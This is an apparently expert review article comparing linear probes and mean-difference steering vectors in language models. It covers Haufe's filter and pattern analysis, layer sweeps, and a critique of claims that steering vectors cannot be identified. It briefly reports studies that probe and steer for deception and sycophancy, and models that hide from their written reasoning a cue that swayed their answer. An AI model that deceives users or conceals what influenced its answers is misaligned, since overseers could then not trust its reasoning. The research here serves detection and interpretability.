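Both brackets are plain numbers, so $\Sigma w$ must point along $\Delta\mu$, and the best $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression with enough data gives the same direction.

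Among all vectors of length 1, the one along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ gives the largest gap between the two classes' average scores, regardless of how widely the scores scatter. Adding $\Delta\mu$ to every state in one class moves that class's average state exactly onto the other's.

Neuroscientists met the same distinction when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the signal was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who trusted such a map could cut in the wrong place. They call the weights a filter and the class difference a pattern. In one of their examples there are two recording channels, with

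$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ only in the first channel, but the discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so it gives the second channel twice the weight. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the discriminant uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first. This raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92 with both. Using $(1, 2)$ as a displacement would mostly change the second channel, where the classes do not differ.

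Haufe and colleagues also provide a formula for getting from a filter to its pattern. For a single probe it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_h\, w},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the states, both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is the average change in one unit when the score rises by 1. If $\pi$ is the share of examples that have the concept, then $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, and multiplying the discriminant by it gives

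$$\Sigma_h \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is again a number, so the result is proportional to the mean difference. In the example, the within-class part alone gives $\Sigma\,(1,2)^\top = (1.02 - 0.60,\; -0.30 + 0.30)^\top = (0.42,\, 0)^\top$, and the second channel drops out. Statisticians call such a channel a suppressor variable, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that, for the unregularised discriminant, the formula removes its influence completely. But the tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) cautions that a weak probe's weights are probably far from optimal and that this problem carries over to the reconstructed pattern.

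### Perfect probes for the same sum

The three-unit network's perfect probes for $i+j$ differ from one another only by multiples of a single vector:

$$w_t = (1, 0, 0) + t\,(-1, 1, -1).$$

Every state the network produces satisfies $h_2 = h_1 + h_3$, so its dot product with $(-1, 1, -1)$ is zero. Adding this vector to a probe's weights therefore doesn't change the probe's readings on those states. But adding it to a state raises $h_2$ by 1, which is why steering with $w_t$ moves the output by $t$.

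In a language model, a probe's weights can vary in many more ways without changing any of the training scores, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the probe's training set often has fewer examples than that. Training produces one of these possible sets of weights, usually one with small values, regardless of what the later layers do.

If the three digits are independent, inputs with a large $i+j$ and inputs with a small one differ by the same amount in their averages of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and don't differ in their average of $h_3$. The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ is therefore proportional to $(1, 1, 0)$. Adding $(1, 1, 0)$ raises the output by 1, as if $i+j had risen by 1 with $k$ unchanged. It also keeps $h_2$ equal to $h_1 + h_3$, which adding $w_1$ did not.

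But $(1,1,0)$ is a poor probe. Its output is $h_1 + h_2 = 2(i+j) + k$, which is 27 when $i+j = 9$ and $k = 9$, but only 20 when $i+j = 10$ and $k = 0$. The vector that makes the right change therefore ranks some inputs in the wrong order, and $w_0$, which is correct on every input, changes nothing.

Applying the formula of Haufe and colleagues to any of the perfect probes gives the good displacement. The covariances of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ with the score $i+j$ are 16.5, 16.5 and 0, and the variance of the score is 16.5, so $a = (1, 1, 0)$ for every $t$. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that, in general, the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, so probes that agree on every example have the same pattern.

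That solves the problem of arbitrary weights, but it leaves two others. One is that the pattern also picks up variables that correlate with the concept in the data. If $k$ tends to rise half as much as $i+j$, then $\Delta\mu$ is proportional to $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$. Adding $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$ raises the output by 1.5, and a third of that increase comes from $k$. The probe $w_0$ would still read $i+j$ correctly on such data, so a confound can distort the mean difference without making a probe less accurate.

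The other problem is that a pattern describes how the states change with the input, not how the output changes with the state. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) finds that when the experimenter sets the stimulus, models that predict the recording from the stimulus support unambiguous causal statements about the stimulus's effect on the recording. In the three-unit network, half of the pattern $(1, 1, 0)$ lies on $h_1$, which the output ignores. The direction that changes the output most per unit of length is $(0, 1, 0)$, which moves it by 1, compared with 0.71 for the mean difference. This direction is neither a good probe for $i+j$ nor the mean difference, so there is no general reason to expect the mean difference to steer best.

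### From the best probe to the mean difference

In language models, the difference between the mean activations of two classes is often a better direction for steering than a probe's weights. Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads. They compared the weights of a logistic-regression probe, the mean difference and a third direction found without labels, and the mean difference worked clearly better than the other two. Marks and Tegmark (2023) also found that the mean difference was the most effective of these directions for changing whether a model treated a statement as true, although in their smallest model it classified statements less accurately than logistic regression did.

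Those comparisons had two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range between them:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the covariance correction is strong. When $\lambda$ is very large, the matrix in the bracket is nearly a multiple of the identity, and $w_\lambda$ points almost exactly along the mean difference. Here $\lambda$ is measured in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-channel example above, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(1, 2)$ at $\lambda = 0$, to about $(1, 0.41)$ at $\lambda = \tau$ and to $(1, 0)$ in the limit of large $\lambda$. In the models studied, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the small-$\lambda$ end is not a true Fisher discriminant. The results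 apply to this family and not directly to probes trained in other ways.

A fair comparison has to account for strength, since a direction can seem to steer better merely by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare all directions at the same side effect, the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

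where $N$ is the set of sentences and $p_0$ the unsteered distribution. This controls disturbance on neutral text only. A direction could still do more damage on the task itself.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood margin between a true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after part of a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

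In all six combinations of model and concept, the most accurate probe was near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. The strongest steering directions were at much larger values of $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases. The ranges of best steering directions and best probes overlapped in only four of the 59, which their rule allows. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference hardly steers anyway.

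A separate claim, that the mean difference steers better than the probe, does not always hold. The next table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, near the best probe, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. In the original runs, the texts used for probing differed from the steering prompts. For example, the sentiment probing texts contained up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24. In the matched runs, both used the same format.

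| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25 | 19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79 | 34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100 | 54 |

With matched texts, the near-probe direction steers much more weakly than the mean difference in five of the six cases and more strongly in one. The exception is truthfulness in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when the researchers dropped an instruction from the prompt. Even there, the strongest steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. In the original runs, an intermediate direction for sentiment also steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

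Geometry explains much of the separation. If only the part of the push along $\Delta\mu$ affects the behaviour, a direction's relative effect should be its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ times the extra strength that the side-effect budget allows. At the probe end, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along $\Delta\mu$. For truthfulness in LLaMA at $\lambda = \tau$, the predicted effect was 38% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured effect was 21%. Over the whole family, predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or higher. The best probe is therefore weak mainly because most of its length goes into weights that cancel noise. The intermediate sentiment directions steered more than predicted, so part of the push at right angles to $\Delta\mu$ must have helped there, as $h_2$ alone does in the three-unit network.

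The gap between the mean difference and the probe was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards it with a direction that mainly captured the difference between questions the model abstains on and questions it can answer. They counted how many of the model's wavering wrong answers turned into "I don't know". The mean difference increased abstentions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while the probe increased them by 32, 28 and 18. The best probes for this concept lay at $3\tau$ or beyond, so they were already closer to the mean difference.

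The distinction between scores and displacements also determines how to carry a direction from one model to another. Let $M_{A\to B}$ be a linear map, fitted on neutral text, that predicts model B's hidden states from model A's, and $M_{B\to A}$ a map fitted the other way. A displacement $\delta$ in A becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in B. A probe has to go by the other map, because scoring B's state with A's probe means first translating that state back:

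$$w_A^\top (M_{B\to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)^\top h_B.$$

Probes carried over in this way kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The cases are also not independent, because they come from three models and two concepts. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which could account for some of the lost steering effect.

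### An apparent reversal for sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the usual pattern for two behaviours and the opposite for a third. They compared mean differences with logistic regression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took directions from the last token, an average over all relevant tokens, or a weighted average whose weights the probe learned (an attention probe). To measure steering, they steered the model while it read a transcript without the behaviour and asked it whether the behaviour was present. A shift of 1 means the answer moved as far as the usual gap between answers for transcripts with and without the behaviour.

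Logistic regression with averaging was the best detector of high-stakes situations in real conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the averaged mean difference. But at the highest steering strength, logistic regression shifted the model's answer by only 0.32, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe and 1.34 for the mean difference. The ranking was the same for deception. For sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), the last-token mean difference was the best detector on a new subject, arithmetic (0.879). But the attention probe steered best, shifting the answer by 0.77, and the averaged mean difference moved the answer 0.92 in the wrong direction at medium strength.

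One possible explanation is that the sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mostly in the final word or so. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, whereas the attention probe can learn to give the final tokens more weight. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference, which might have worked well, so their experiment can't show that the best detector steers badly here. It also doesn't support steering with ordinary probe weights, because the effect of logistic regression with averaging stayed within 0.07 of zero for sycophancy.

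The ranking also depends on which behaviour is measured. When another language model rated the steered model's own replies for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, the averaged mean-difference direction at medium strength raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, though the replies' coherence dropped to about 4 out of 10. No other direction had much effect. The same setting had made the model detect less sycophancy in a transcript. This evidence is thin, because there were only 24 replies per setting and nobody had checked the judge against people, but it does show that a claim about which direction steers best means little unless it specifies the behaviour.

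### Does a more accurate probe steer better?

Even if a probe's weights make a poor steering vector, its accuracy might still indicate where steering will work. To first order, adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state changes a measured output by

$$\alpha\, g^\top v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each unit. In the three-unit network $g = (0, 1, 0)$. The accuracy of a probe depends on how the hidden states are distributed, which is the work of the layers up to that point, while $g$ depends on the layers after it.

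In Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep, the steering effect differed greatly between layers with nearly the same probe accuracy. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the best AUROC was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the mean difference's steering effect fell from 0.455 to 0.011. For sentiment in the same model, the AUROC also barely changed between layers 8 and 28, but the steering effect rose from 0.228 to 1.135.

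In speech recognition, the relation between probe accuracy and steering benefit varies from case to case. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce transcription errors for groups of speakers by steering towards groups that the models transcribe better. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, probe accuracy and steering benefit were uncorrelated across layers ($\rho = 0.004$). For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64 with class averages on one dataset and 0.51 with probe directions on another. These positive correlations deserve some caution because neighbouring layers resemble each other, and two smooth curves over 24 layers can easily rise and fall together. The effects were also tiny, with no group's error rate falling by as much as 0.7 percentage points in the 22 settings selected for a rerun.

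Bourrel and colleagues also show why researchers should not use a probe to measure whether steering worked. In one setting, pushing states along a probe's direction raised the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.87%, but the word error rate got slightly worse. Adding $w$ to a state $h$ raises the score $w^\top h$ more than adding any other vector of the same length, so a probe for the same attribute one layer later is likely to respond whether or not the transcription improves.

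In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the starkest negative result. They trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer to a trivia question would be wrong, then steered the model to correct the wrong answers. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 settings they tested (seven models at six strengths each). The steering direction was a difference of class averages, computed after compressing the hidden states to their main components, although they describe it as derived from the probe. The result is therefore evidence against steering with a kind of mean difference, and it does not show whether probe weights would have done worse.

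It is also a hard test, because the probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and the push acted at a single position. More fundamentally, a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may track how sure the model is, and making a model surer does not supply a missing fact. The experiment on "unknown" fits this reading. Among wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt, steering towards "unknown" corrected 3 to 11%, and a random direction corrected 6 to 9%, but steering towards "unknown" greatly increased abstention. Since even random pushes correct a few such answers, a rate of exactly zero in 42 settings raises doubt about whether the push had much effect.

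Two other studies did find good predictors of steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

Across 38 datasets and many layers, the correlation between the SNR and the effect of mean-difference steering was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. The SNR does not measure how well a probe can separate the classes. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel records signal plus heartbeat and a second records only heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly however strong the heartbeat is, so a probe can be perfect even when the SNR is close to zero.

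The SNR does determine how accurately one can estimate the mean difference. With $n$ independently drawn examples per class, the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared length of $\Delta\mu$, is $1/(n \cdot \mathrm{SNR})$. With a hundred examples per class, the relative squared error is 10% at an SNR of 0.1, but at 0.01 the error is as large as the vector itself. A synthetic experiment by Bhattarai and Alhanai supports this explanation. In artificial hidden states with a known concept direction, the SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. They acknowledge that the link to steering in real models is still a correlation.

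The other predictor concerns the later layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the logit lens gives the right word. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state to see which word it would predict. Across 24 concepts in five models, the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering by the mean difference. A trained probe did not help in choosing a layer, because in Gemma-2-2B it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. In terms of the formula above, the logit lens works because it substitutes the final output step for the unknown $g$.

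Part of that correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stays above 0.8 in three others. Billa also traced the causes of some exceptions. The mean difference for odd and even numbers did not point towards the word "odd". The mean difference for gender did point towards "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4. The method also suits concepts that can be expressed as a single next word. Steering worked mostly in late layers for these concepts, but LLaMA's truthfulness direction worked best at layer 10 of 32 and had almost no effect near the end.

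## What steering results can and cannot pin down

The first-order effect of steering, $\alpha\, g^\top v$, depends on $v$ only through its dot product with the gradient $g$, so very different vectors can have the same effect. In the three-unit network, adding $(1, 1, 0)$, $(0, 1, 1)$ or $(7, 1, -3)$ to the hidden state raises the output by exactly 1.

Raising the digit $i$ by 1 changes the hidden state by $(1, 1, 0)$, and raising $k$ by 1 changes it by $(0, 1, 1)$. No change of the digits produces $(7, 1, -3)$, because raising $i$ by 7 and lowering $k$ by 3 would raise $h_2$ by $7 - 3 = 4$, not 1. Someone who sees only the output might discard $(7, 1, -3)$ as unnatural, but still couldn't tell a vector for $i$ from a vector for $k$.

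### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general claim of this kind about language models. They call two steering vectors $v$ and $v'$ observationally equivalent if no prompt $x$ and no strength $\alpha$ can tell them apart:

$$F\big(h(x) + \alpha v\big) = F\big(h(x) + \alpha v'\big) \quad \text{for all } x, \alpha.$$

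Here $F$ is all the layers after the steered one. It turns a hidden state into logits, the scores for each possible next token before they become probabilities. A vector $v$ is identifiable if its only equivalents are multiples of itself. Their proposition is that steering vectors are never identifiable without further assumptions, because every $v$ has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

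The main argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension of the hidden state. Each row is the gradient of one token's logit. For small pushes,

$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v.$$

The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$. For any such vector and any number $\beta$,

$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + \beta v_0$ have the same first-order effect. If $v_0$ is not zero and $v$ has any first-order effect at all, $v$ cannot be a multiple of $v_0$, which has none. Different values of $\beta$ therefore give different directions, and there are infinitely many of them.

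The converse also holds. If $Jv = Jv'$, then $J(v' - v) = 0$, so the equivalence class of $v$ is exactly $v$ plus the null space of $J$. Steering results therefore identify $Jv$, or equivalently the component of $v$ orthogonal to the null space, because $J$ removes only the component in the null space.

In the three-unit network, the identified part of all three vectors is $(0, 1, 0)$. This is the shortest vector in the class, but no change of the digits corresponds to it, because it raises $h_2$ while leaving $h_1$ and $h_3$ unchanged.

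### What the proof leaves open

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove the full proposition. The definition requires equal outputs at every steering strength and on every prompt, whereas $Jv_0 = 0$ guarantees them only at small steering strengths on the prompt for which $J$ was computed.

Suppose the output of the three-unit network were $h_2 + (h_1 - 5)^2$. On the input $(2, 3, 4)$, where $h_1 = 5$, the slope along $h_1$ is zero, so $(1, 0, 0)$ lies in the null space. But adding three times this vector raises the output from 9 to 18. On the input $(2, 4, 4)$, where $h_1 = 6$, the slope is 2, so $(1, 0, 0)$ is not in the null space.

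For two vectors to agree on many prompts, their difference must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian:

$$v' - v \in \ker J(x_1) \cap \ker J(x_2) \cap \dots \cap \ker J(x_N),$$

where $\ker$ denotes the null space. Each new prompt can only shrink this set. In the first version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath argued that more prompts need not help, but their illustration simply supposes that every prompt tests the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions. Whether real prompts do so is the very thing one would want to know.

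Even for a single prompt, the zero vector may be the only vector that has no effect. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the Jacobian $J$ has far more rows than columns, so it can have full column rank and therefore a trivial null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that $J$ has rank at least 1, which allows full rank.

Models such as Llama and Qwen have one nearly null direction because they rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits. A push that only lengthens this state therefore has almost no effect. Such a push points along the state itself, so its direction differs from prompt to prompt.

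Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the *effective* rank of $J$ to be far below the number of dimensions. To get the effective rank, one counts only the singular values (the factors by which $J$ stretches vectors along its principal axes) above some small fraction $\epsilon$ of the largest, such as $10^{-4}$. They may well be right. A vector $v_0$ built from the neglected axes has a small effect but not necessarily a zero one:

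$$\lVert J v_0 \rVert \le \epsilon\, \sigma_{\max} \lVert v_0 \rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. That would be equivalence enough for most practical purposes, as long as nobody multiplied $v_0$ by ten thousand. It does have to be measured, though.

The latest version of the paper reports effective ranks of 57 to 139, but these are calculated from the covariance of the hidden states, not from $J$. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified a link between the two. Covariance describes how the hidden states vary, not how the output responds to them. In the three-unit network, the states vary along $(1, 0, -1)$ whenever $i$ rises and $k$ falls by the same amount, without affecting the output. They never vary along $(-1, 1, -1)$, although a change in that direction would affect the output.

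A second argument avoids the linear approximation. If we multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix $A$ and undo this by multiplying the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the network's outputs stay the same, and adding $Av$ in the new network has the same effect as adding $v$ in the old one. This is a change of units, like recording $h_1$ in tenths. It doesn't produce two vectors with the same effect in *one* network, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that nobody can exploit it in a frozen model. It is mostly harmless, but it means that the cosine between two steering vectors depends on the units and is not determined by the function that the network computes.

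The definition also leaves out evidence that most researchers have. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume the researcher has access to the hidden states at the steered layer, but they compare vectors only by their effect on the output. A researcher who can observe the hidden states while varying $i$ and $k$ separately can easily distinguish $(1, 1, 0)$ from $(0, 1, 1)$. Similarly, the mean difference is an ordinary average, so it can be estimated more precisely with more data. But steering results alone don't show whether the mean difference is the concept's direction or one of many vectors with the same effect.

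### With only a few scores, the argument is much stronger

Most steering experiments compare a single score, such as the average formality of the model's replies, rather than 50,000 logits. To first order, steering changes that average by $\alpha\, \bar g^\top v$, where $\bar g$ is the score's average gradient over the prompts. The Jacobian then has a single row, so its rank is at most 1. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the null space has at least 4,095, regardless of the model's internals.

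Measuring more scores shrinks the null space only slowly. Average scores for five traits leave a null space of at least 4,091 dimensions, and separate scores for one trait on each of 100 prompts leave at least 3,996. This version of the argument needs no assumption about effective rank. It still holds only to first order, but it covers what researchers usually do when they report that a vector "works".

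It also predicts that a random perturbation will rarely change any one score much, even if it changes the logits a great deal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$.

### Random perturbations of a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering at a middle layer. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message about the same topic, and took the mean difference as $v$. They drew random vectors $v_\perp$ at right angles to $v$ and compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v + v_\perp$. They had the models write ten replies to each of 100 new prompts under each vector, and scored every reply between 0 and 1 using a formula based on marker words and style.

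The latest version covers five traits, but the next table gives results from an earlier version with three traits and ten random perturbations for each. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and by convention anything under 0.2 is negligible. The last column shows the results of steering with $v_\perp$ alone.

| Model | Trait | Cohen's $d$ between $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ | Correlation of their scores | $v_\perp$ alone, relative to $v$ |
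|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The last column gave the main result of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the paper's ICLR 2026 version, whose abstract reports that orthogonal perturbations are 95–100% as effective as the original vector. But this result undermines the experiment, because the columns together suggest that the original steering vector hardly changed the score. Let $s(u)$ be the first-order change in the score from adding $u$. If $v + v_\perp$ has the same effect as $v$, then $s(v_\perp) = 0$. If $v_\perp$ alone also has the same effect as $v$, then $s(v) = s(v_\perp) = 0$.

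A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the first-order effects of many random vectors average out to zero. They can't reliably produce 100% of the increases in formality, politeness and humour. The percentages are much easier to explain as ratios of raw scores. Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.90, steering with $v$ gives 0.92, and steering with $v_\perp$ gives 0.90. Then $v_\perp$ reaches 98% of the score under $v$ but produces none of the increase.

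Across four steering strengths in Qwen, the average formality scores for $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ differed by less than 0.022, which Venkatesh and Kurapath describe as a deviation of under 2.5%. This suggests that the scores were around 0.9, close to the top of the scale, where steering towards formality has little room to show an effect.

A comparison with the unsteered model would settle the matter. Even the latest version has one only in a test on logits and at the zero-strength point of the plot for formality. What one would want for every trait is the share of the increase that survives the perturbation,

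$$\rho = \frac{\text{score}(v + v_\perp) - \text{score}(0)}{\text{score}(v) - \text{score}(0)},$$

where $\text{score}(0)$ is the score without steering. Cohen's $d$ can't replace this, because it measures the difference against the spread of scores from one reply to the next and not against the effect of steering. If steering raises formality by $d = 0.1$ and the perturbation cancels all of it, the difference between the two is still only 0.1, which counts as negligible.

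Failing to find a large difference does not show equivalence. To show equivalence, a researcher has to fix a margin in advance, say 10% of the steering effect, and then find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Venkatesh and Kurapath did set two criteria, a $d$ below 0.2 and a high correlation between the scores. The correlations in the table run from 0.016 to 0.414. They could be low just because the model samples its words at random, in which case two batches of replies under the *same* vector would correlate just as weakly. Without that comparison, we can't conclude much from the correlations either way.

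The size of the perturbation relative to $v$ matters too. In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled $v_\perp$ so that $v + v_\perp$ was about as long as $v$. Because the two are at right angles, $v_\perp$ must then be short. If the sum is at most 5% longer than $v$, for example, $v_\perp$ is at most 32% as long as $v$, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least 0.95. In the behavioural tests of the latest version, $v_\perp$ has length 1, but they don't give the length of $v$. The perturbation turns the vector by 45 degrees if $v$ also has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if $v$ has length 10, in which case a large change in the effect would be surprising.

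Venkatesh and Kurapath also repeated the comparison with prompts on unfamiliar topics, prompts in other genres such as tweets, and questions about safety. In the earlier version, all 24 values of $d$ in this test exceeded 0.2, including those for ordinary prompts, and seven exceeded 0.5. In the latest version, the value for ordinary prompts is about 0.7. The equivalence therefore fails by their own threshold, although they conclude that it persists when the prompts change.

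### Do the perturbations leave the logits alone?

The definition is about logits, so comparing logits directly is a better test than a formality score. In the latest version, steering Qwen towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7. Adding the perturbation, which here has the same length as $v$, moved them by another 40.9, or 94% as far.

This is hard to reconcile with the low effective ranks. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has about $\sqrt{r/d}$ of its length in a given $r$-dimensional subspace, which is 12% for 59 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 26% for 139 of Qwen's 2,048. Suppose Qwen's output responded about equally to 139 dimensions and to no others, and $v$ lay mostly within them. The perturbation should then have moved the logits roughly a quarter as far as $v$ did. So either the output responds to many more dimensions, or $v$ has hardly more of its length in the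 sensitive ones than a random vector does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \text{logits}(v) - \text{logits}(v + v_\perp)\rVert}{\lVert \text{logits}(v) - \text{logits}(v_{\text{rand}})\rVert},$$

where $v_{\text{rand}}$ is a random vector as long as $v$. They take values below 1 as evidence that orthogonal perturbations preserve the output better than random directions do. But the two vectors in the numerator differ by $v_\perp$, which has length $\lVert v \rVert$, while the two in the denominator differ by $v - v_{\text{rand}}$, which has a length of about $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v \rVert$. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give $R = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The six ratios in the earlier version range from 0.49 to 0.90 and average 0.70. In the latest version, Qwen's are about 0.71.

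Adding the perturbation usually left the most likely next token unchanged (in 81 to 96% of cases in the earlier version). But this may be because perturbations of this size seldom change the top token, whatever their direction.

### Dissimilar vectors with similar effects

Adding a little noise to a vector is a weak test of whether different vectors can have the same effect. Comparing vectors built by different methods is more informative. In the latest version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath take a second vector for each trait from the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Its cosine with the mean difference ranges from $-0.54$ to $+0.32$, so the vectors are clearly different. The comparison still needs an unsteered baseline, because two vectors that have no effect would also match. The baseline matters more when the cosine is $-0.54$, because the two vectors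 then point partly in opposite directions.

Better evidence comes from a study of whether models admit what influenced their answers. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They then steered the models towards mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. They built the steering vector in four ways:

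- the mean difference between the model's own responses that mention the cue and those that don't,
- the same difference for responses written from a template,
- a vector that gradient descent optimised to make the model produce reasoning that mentions the particular cue,
- a vector optimised in the same way for a general statement that the model will consider the hints in the problem.

When all four vectors were scaled to the same length, each raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses that mention the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points on questions from the MMLU benchmark. The ordinary mean difference raised it from 62% to 89%.

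The optimised vectors were very different from the mean differences. The cosine between an optimised vector and a mean difference never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value, which is hardly more than one would expect from two random vectors. The two mean differences had a cosine of 0.80 with each other, and the two optimised vectors had a cosine of 0.43.

Nguyen and colleagues measured these cosines on GPQA, where they steered at layer 15, but the large effects are from MMLU, an easier benchmark where they steered at layer 10. On GPQA, the mean difference raised the share in Gemma-3 12B by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. So the study does not show that nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same large effect on the same questions, though it would be a little surprising if the MMLU vectors turned out to be closely aligned. The two smaller models provide no further evidence, because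 steering had little effect on them whichever vector was used.

In another comparison, Nguyen and colleagues did find a clear effect. A vector built from a third benchmark, BBH, also made Gemma-3 12B mention the cue more often on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. But the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10. The layers in between could turn the BBH vector into something like the MMLU vector, so a low cosine between vectors from different layers is weaker evidence that they affect the model differently than a low cosine between vectors from the same layer.

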